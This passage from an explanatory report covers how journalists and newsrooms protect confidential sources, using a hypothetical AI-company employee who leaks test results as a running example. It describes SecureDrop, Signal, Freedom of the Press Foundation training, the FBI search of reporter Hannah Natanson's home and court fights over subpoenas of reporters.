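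If the employee has decided to hand over the table of results, SecureDrop is the best fit. The table is far below the size limit, the newsroom can open it safely, and it provides some of the credibility that a name would otherwise provide. A reporter can compare it with the published statement, ask an outside expert whether it looks genuine and ask the company about it. The employee should explain in the message which statement the table contradicts, which version of the model it covers and whether the team later threw out the run. They would then have to keep returning to SecureDrop to answer questions, perhaps for weeks, always from a network that isn't their own.

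SecureDrop would not change how the employee obtained the table or remove any marks it carries. Mailing a printout would avoid Tor and the codename, but it would create a record of the printing and probably end the conversation after one letter. Signal would be faster, but it would leave the app, and perhaps the table, on the employee's phone, and a story about a finished test may not need the speed.

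If the employee has only information to give, the reporter has to consider that a stranger could have invented it. Signal is probably the better choice in this case, if the employee is willing to tell the reporter who they are. They can use a username on a personal phone that the company doesn't manage, talk through the story in an encrypted call and show that they work there. They should agree on confidentiality with the reporter before giving their name. The newsroom will then know who they are, and anyone who gets into the reporter's phone may find out too.

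An employee who can't accept that should use SecureDrop for the information too, and give the reporter something to check. The date of the test and the reported success rate would help, but each detail also narrows down who the source could be. Anyone who overheard colleagues talking could claim that "the model helped more than the company said", and no newspaper would print that on an anonymous stranger's word. Only the ten people who saw the table, or someone they told, could supply the exact figure. The employee might reasonably start with the general claim and the date, and hold back the figure until the reporter has explained how the story would use it.

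## How newsrooms are trained to receive tips and protect sources

The employee in the invented case can choose a channel carefully only if they read about the channels before writing to anyone, and many sources don't. A source's first message may therefore leave a trail before any journalist can advise them, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation calls the first contact problem. In its example, someone at the office uses their employer's computer to email a newsroom about workplace abuse. The reporter can suggest a safer channel, but by then the employer may have all the clues it needs to identify the source.

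### Reaching sources before they write

FPF advises newsrooms to advertise safe channels widely, long before anyone plans to use them. The Globe and Mail promotes its SecureDrop on the front page of its print edition, and The New York Times regularly posts links to its tip page on social media. Such advertising reaches people who would never have looked for a tip page. People who see the details in a printed newspaper also avoid the incriminating traces that an online search may leave in their browser history and their internet provider's logs.

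In January 2013, Edward Snowden wanted to reach the filmmaker Laura Poitras but couldn't find her encryption key, so he wrote anonymously to Micah Lee, then FPF's chief technology officer, for help. Once he had the key, he suggested that Lee tweet its fingerprint, a short code for checking that a key is genuine. Pyrgiotis and Weber ask trainees whether they would go to that much trouble, and most people with a complaint about their employer probably wouldn't.

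FPF also wants newsrooms to tell sources what not to do, such as writing from work or telling people who don't need to know. In 2010, while leaking classified documents, Chelsea Manning confided in Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, over encrypted chat. Encryption could not stop Lamo from sharing the messages, and they were published even though he had assured her that none of it was for print.

A tip page should give each channel's drawbacks as well as its advantages, but briefly, to avoid scaring people away. A source who reads only that Signal is encrypted may assume it also makes them anonymous. Newsrooms can remove some risks themselves. KQED, a California broadcaster, publishes a Signal username and a QR code instead of a phone number, so sources have no number to save in their contacts.

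### The address of the tip page

The Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends that newsrooms put their tip page at an address like newsroom.org/tips rather than tips.newsroom.org. Before opening a website, a browser looks up the server's IP address, usually through the internet provider's domain name service. The provider sees the domain name in this lookup, but not what comes after the slash. Someone opening newsroom.org/tips therefore looks like any other reader of newsroom.org, while the lookup for tips.newsroom.org also shows the provider the word "tips".

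This helps only against someone watching the network. The 12 employees in the earlier example would have been on the list with either form of address, because their work browsers had recorded a visit to the tip page.

Pyrgiotis and Weber also tell the newsroom's IT staff to keep trackers off the page and to make sure that neither the newsroom nor its hosting company keeps logs, so that there are no records for anyone to demand. The page should also work without JavaScript, because sources who have followed SecureDrop's instructions will have turned it off.

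### When a source has already written from work

Suppose the AI employee read none of this and emailed a reporter from their work account. FPF tells the reporter to judge the danger by asking much the same questions it gives sources about who might investigate. The answers are discouraging when the investigator would be a large AI company, and FPF wants the reporter to be honest about that.

The guidance says there is no bulletproof solution. Its best suggestion is to put the source in touch with someone at a different news organisation over a safer channel. If the second outlet publishes the story, the email in the company's archive will be to a newspaper that had no visible part in it.

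How much it helps to refer the source to a competitor depends on what the email said. An email saying "I work in testing and would like to talk" might have been about something else. One that describes the table of results identifies the employee whichever outlet publishes the story, because the company can read it. FPF also warns that an investigator may be suspicious of contact with any news organisation. Only ten people saw the results, and a search of their mailboxes for messages to journalists would soon find this one. Reality Winner's emails about a podcast were enough to set her apart from five colleagues. Referral probably works better for a source in a large group, where several people have ordinary reasons to write to the press. It also requires a reporter to give away a good story, which some will be reluctant to do.

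### The training programme

The Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) teaches journalists, newsrooms, filmmakers and students how to handle online threats, limit surveillance and protect their sources. Newsrooms can request a session through a form on FPF's website. FPF says it trained 1,436 journalists in 2023, 2,286 in 2024 and 3,369 in 2025. An earlier year-end appeal for donations (Freedom of the Press Foundation, 2025) gives 3,335 for 2025, probably because the year wasn't over. FPF calls all these trainees journalists, but its summary of 2024 describes that year's group as journalists, students and media-makers.

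Over the past decade the trainers have often worked with journalists abroad, but in 2025 the greatest need was in the United States. That year FPF launched the Journalist Assistance Network with the Committee to Protect Journalists, the International Women's Media Foundation, PEN America and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The network combines digital, physical and legal help. FPF also wants journalism schools to teach digital security. In a 2026 newsletter, *The FBI tried to break into a reporter's phone*, Shelton invited professors to join an early-stage project to help them add the subject to their courses.

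Pyrgiotis and Weber's session at Dataharvest, a European conference for investigative journalists, is an example of what a course can contain. Its five parts follow a tip through the newsroom:

1. How sources learn where to send a tip.
2. How to secure the phone that receives Signal messages, with a demonstration of GrapheneOS, a hardened version of Android.
3. How to secure the physical surroundings.
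4. How to use SecureDrop with the Qubes operating system.
5. How to store, share and publish the material without exposing the source.

The last part includes a method for checking whether anyone has opened a parcel. The sender vacuum-seals a USB drive in a bag of mixed beans and photographs both sides, and an app later compares the pattern of beans with the photographs. Ordinary tamper-evident bags are simpler, but the trainers show someone defeating one with a syringe of acetone. Most reporters will never need this method, but nearly all carry a phone that could expose a source.

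### Fake whistleblowers and phishing

Newsrooms that invite strangers to send files also attract attackers. The fake whistleblower who approached the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists offered a link, but a malicious document could serve the same purpose. Dangerzone guards against this by opening documents in an isolated environment. It handles more than 20 file types, including PDFs, Office files and images. Pyrgiotis and Weber recommend cleaning files even if the first reporter has a secure computer, because the editor or outside expert who receives the file next may not have one.

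Dangerzone can't tell whether a document is genuine, and it doesn't help when an attacker asks for a password or code. In January 2026, dozens of journalists received Signal messages from an account posing as a "Signal Security Support ChatBot". The messages warned of suspicious activity, asked for their verification code, and told them not to share it with anyone else, even Signal employees. Pyrgiotis and Weber suggest that the attackers may have wanted to take over the accounts to read messages and see who was talking to whom. They recommend Signal's registration lock, which requires a PIN to register the number on another device.

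### The search of Hannah Natanson's home

On 14 January 2026, as part of an investigation into one contractor, Perez-Lugones, the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter whose messages agents had found on the contractor's phone. Agents took her phone, two laptops, a watch, an audio recorder and a portable drive. Natanson covered the federal workforce and had written that she had 1,169 Signal contacts who were current or former federal employees, according to CJR's *Nothing Is Secure* (2026).

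The agents got into Natanson's work laptop. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, they told her to unlock it with her fingerprint, then photographed and made audio recordings of its Signal conversations. Pyrgiotis and Weber, who mention video instead of audio, explain that the agents had noticed disappearing messages were turned on.

The FBI could not extract data from her iPhone, at least partly because it was in Lockdown Mode. This optional Apple setting disables some features and blocks accessories from connecting while the phone is locked, and forensic tools usually connect by USB. But Lockdown Mode on the phone did not protect the conversations that were also on the laptop.

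FPF drew several lessons from the search:

- **Biometrics.** The search papers suggest that agents had permission to make Natanson use her finger or face to unlock devices. FPF advises turning these methods off before a situation such as airport security, and considering a passcode instead on a desktop computer. It also suggests shutting computers down at night, because many raids happen before dawn and disk encryption gives full protection only until someone enters the passcode.
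- **Signal on a computer.** The desktop app is convenient, but it adds another device on which someone can read the messages. FPF leaves the choice to the reporter.
- **Message retention.** Reporters sometimes need to keep messages, but they can set the rest to disappear.
- **Encrypted storage.** Audio recorders and cameras usually can't encrypt what they hold, so reporters should move the files to an encrypted computer promptly.

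In separate advice after the raid, the Freedom of the Press Foundation suggests that reporters work out what they still have from an old sensitive story, including drafts, recordings and cloud copies. If the newsroom wants to keep the material, an editor can hold an encrypted copy while the reporter deletes theirs. Reporters can't count on wiping a seized device remotely, because investigators cut it off from networks early on, and wiping it can create legal trouble.

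Disappearing messages helped justify the search in this case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the finding of probable cause rested mainly on three allegations: that the contractor and Natanson had used Signal to exchange classified information, that they had set their messages to delete after a day, and that the contractor had repeatedly given Natanson secrets that appeared in her articles days later. The third allegation was much stronger than the others and might well have been enough alone. But keeping every message would have given the agents far more to photograph.

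### What the courts decided

A week after the search, Magistrate Judge William Porter ordered the government to preserve the devices but not examine them. On 24 February he ruled that the court would review the contents itself and return whatever the warrant did not cover. The government had wanted its own "filter team" to remove protected material before prosecutors saw the rest. Porter compared this to leaving "the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026).

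The dispute was largely about the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which generally forbids the government to search for or seize journalists' work materials in a criminal investigation. Among other exceptions, the Act allows searches when the journalist is a suspect in certain offences. The government did not claim that Natanson was a suspect. It argued that the Act didn't apply because the search was for contraband, and that a judge would struggle to recognise classified passages. It also conceded that the devices almost certainly held protected material.

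District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld Porter's order on 4 May. He reasoned that only a handful of documents might be relevant, while more than a thousand were not. He also reasoned that the government's reading would in effect cancel the law whenever a device held both protected and unprotected files. The government could still receive the relevant files after the judge's review. The Reporters Committee lists no later ruling.

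The rulings limited what the government could read, but some of the harm came from the seizure itself. The agents had apparently photographed the laptop's chats before a judge told them to stop. Newsday reported that a lawyer for the Post told the court that Natanson's sources had "dried up".

### Attempts to make journalists name their sources

A reporter who secures every device can still be ordered to testify. In February 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed Matthew Cole, a freelance reporter who had worked on a New York Times story about a failed military operation in North Korea. In July a magistrate judge recommended rejecting his attempt to block the subpoena, and a hearing was due on 19 November. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist's sources* reports that the department had secretly obtained Cole's phone records.

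Investigators also seek records from the companies that carry journalists' messages. On 10 November, a federal appeals court ruled on an order for LinkedIn to hand over records of several journalists' communications. Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications* that the order covered 18 months in which the journalists had worked on nearly 1,000 stories, and would have exposed every confidential source they had dealt with on the site. The court found the order far too broad and told the lower court to narrow it, but refused to cancel it. The ruling may protect sources who had contacted the journalists about other matters, but it may not protect the source of the leak.

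The case of Catherine Herridge, a former Fox News reporter, matters most for the AI employee because a private person brought it. Yanping Chen, a scientist, is suing the government over leaked details of an FBI investigation into her, and wants Herridge to name her sources. A judge fined Herridge $800 a day for refusing. In August, a judge returned the $14,400 she had paid and suspended the fine while she asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Stern, 2026, *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources*). If the court declines, the fines will resume and she could be jailed. Stern, FPF's director of advocacy, argues that no individual's claim for damages should outweigh the confidentiality that investigative reporting needs. Chen might answer that she can't prove her case without the sources' names.

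An AI company could similarly sue over the leak and subpoena the reporter. An employee who had given the reporter their name would then depend on the reporter's willingness to accept fines or worse.

### Does the training work?

Attendance figures show that journalists want the training, but not whether they work differently afterwards. FPF's account of its 2025 training gives the number of people trained and a participant's praise, but no measure of what they changed. Pyrgiotis and Weber offer two successes, the Radio New Zealand leak and the case of KRIK, a Serbian news outlet. KRIK protected a source by withholding the original of a secret recording from prosecutors, who threatened it with a fine. Both cases support the advice, but trainers naturally choose examples that went well, and neither case is evidence that a course caused the outcome.

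Lockdown Mode kept the FBI out of Natanson's phone, but agents got her chats from the desktop app on her laptop, which was unlocked with her fingerprint. She had consulted the Post's lawyers about handling her many tips, and as a result she asked sources for a picture of their government ID, never wrote down names, and used a private browser and an encrypted drive. Runa Sandvik, a former head of information security at The New York Times, told CJR that nobody had been consulted about digital security, and suggested Tor or a VPN for browsing. Tor would not have protected the messages on an unlocked laptop. The ID pictures deserved more scrutiny because, although they confirm a source's identity, keeping them puts the source's name on the reporter's device.

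After the search, other Post staff wondered whether managers had given them enough guidance. The executive editor, Matt Murray, told them that the whole institution stood by press freedom and that the paper was in close touch with Natanson and its own lawyers. The Post did not answer CJR's questions.

Some of the training's effects would be easy to check from outside, because anyone can see whether a newsroom's tip page has the right kind of address, loads trackers or warns sources not to write from work. Comparing these pages before and after a course would show whether newsrooms had followed that part of the advice. Checking whether reporters still keep old messages on their laptops would be harder, because the newsroom would have to let someone look.
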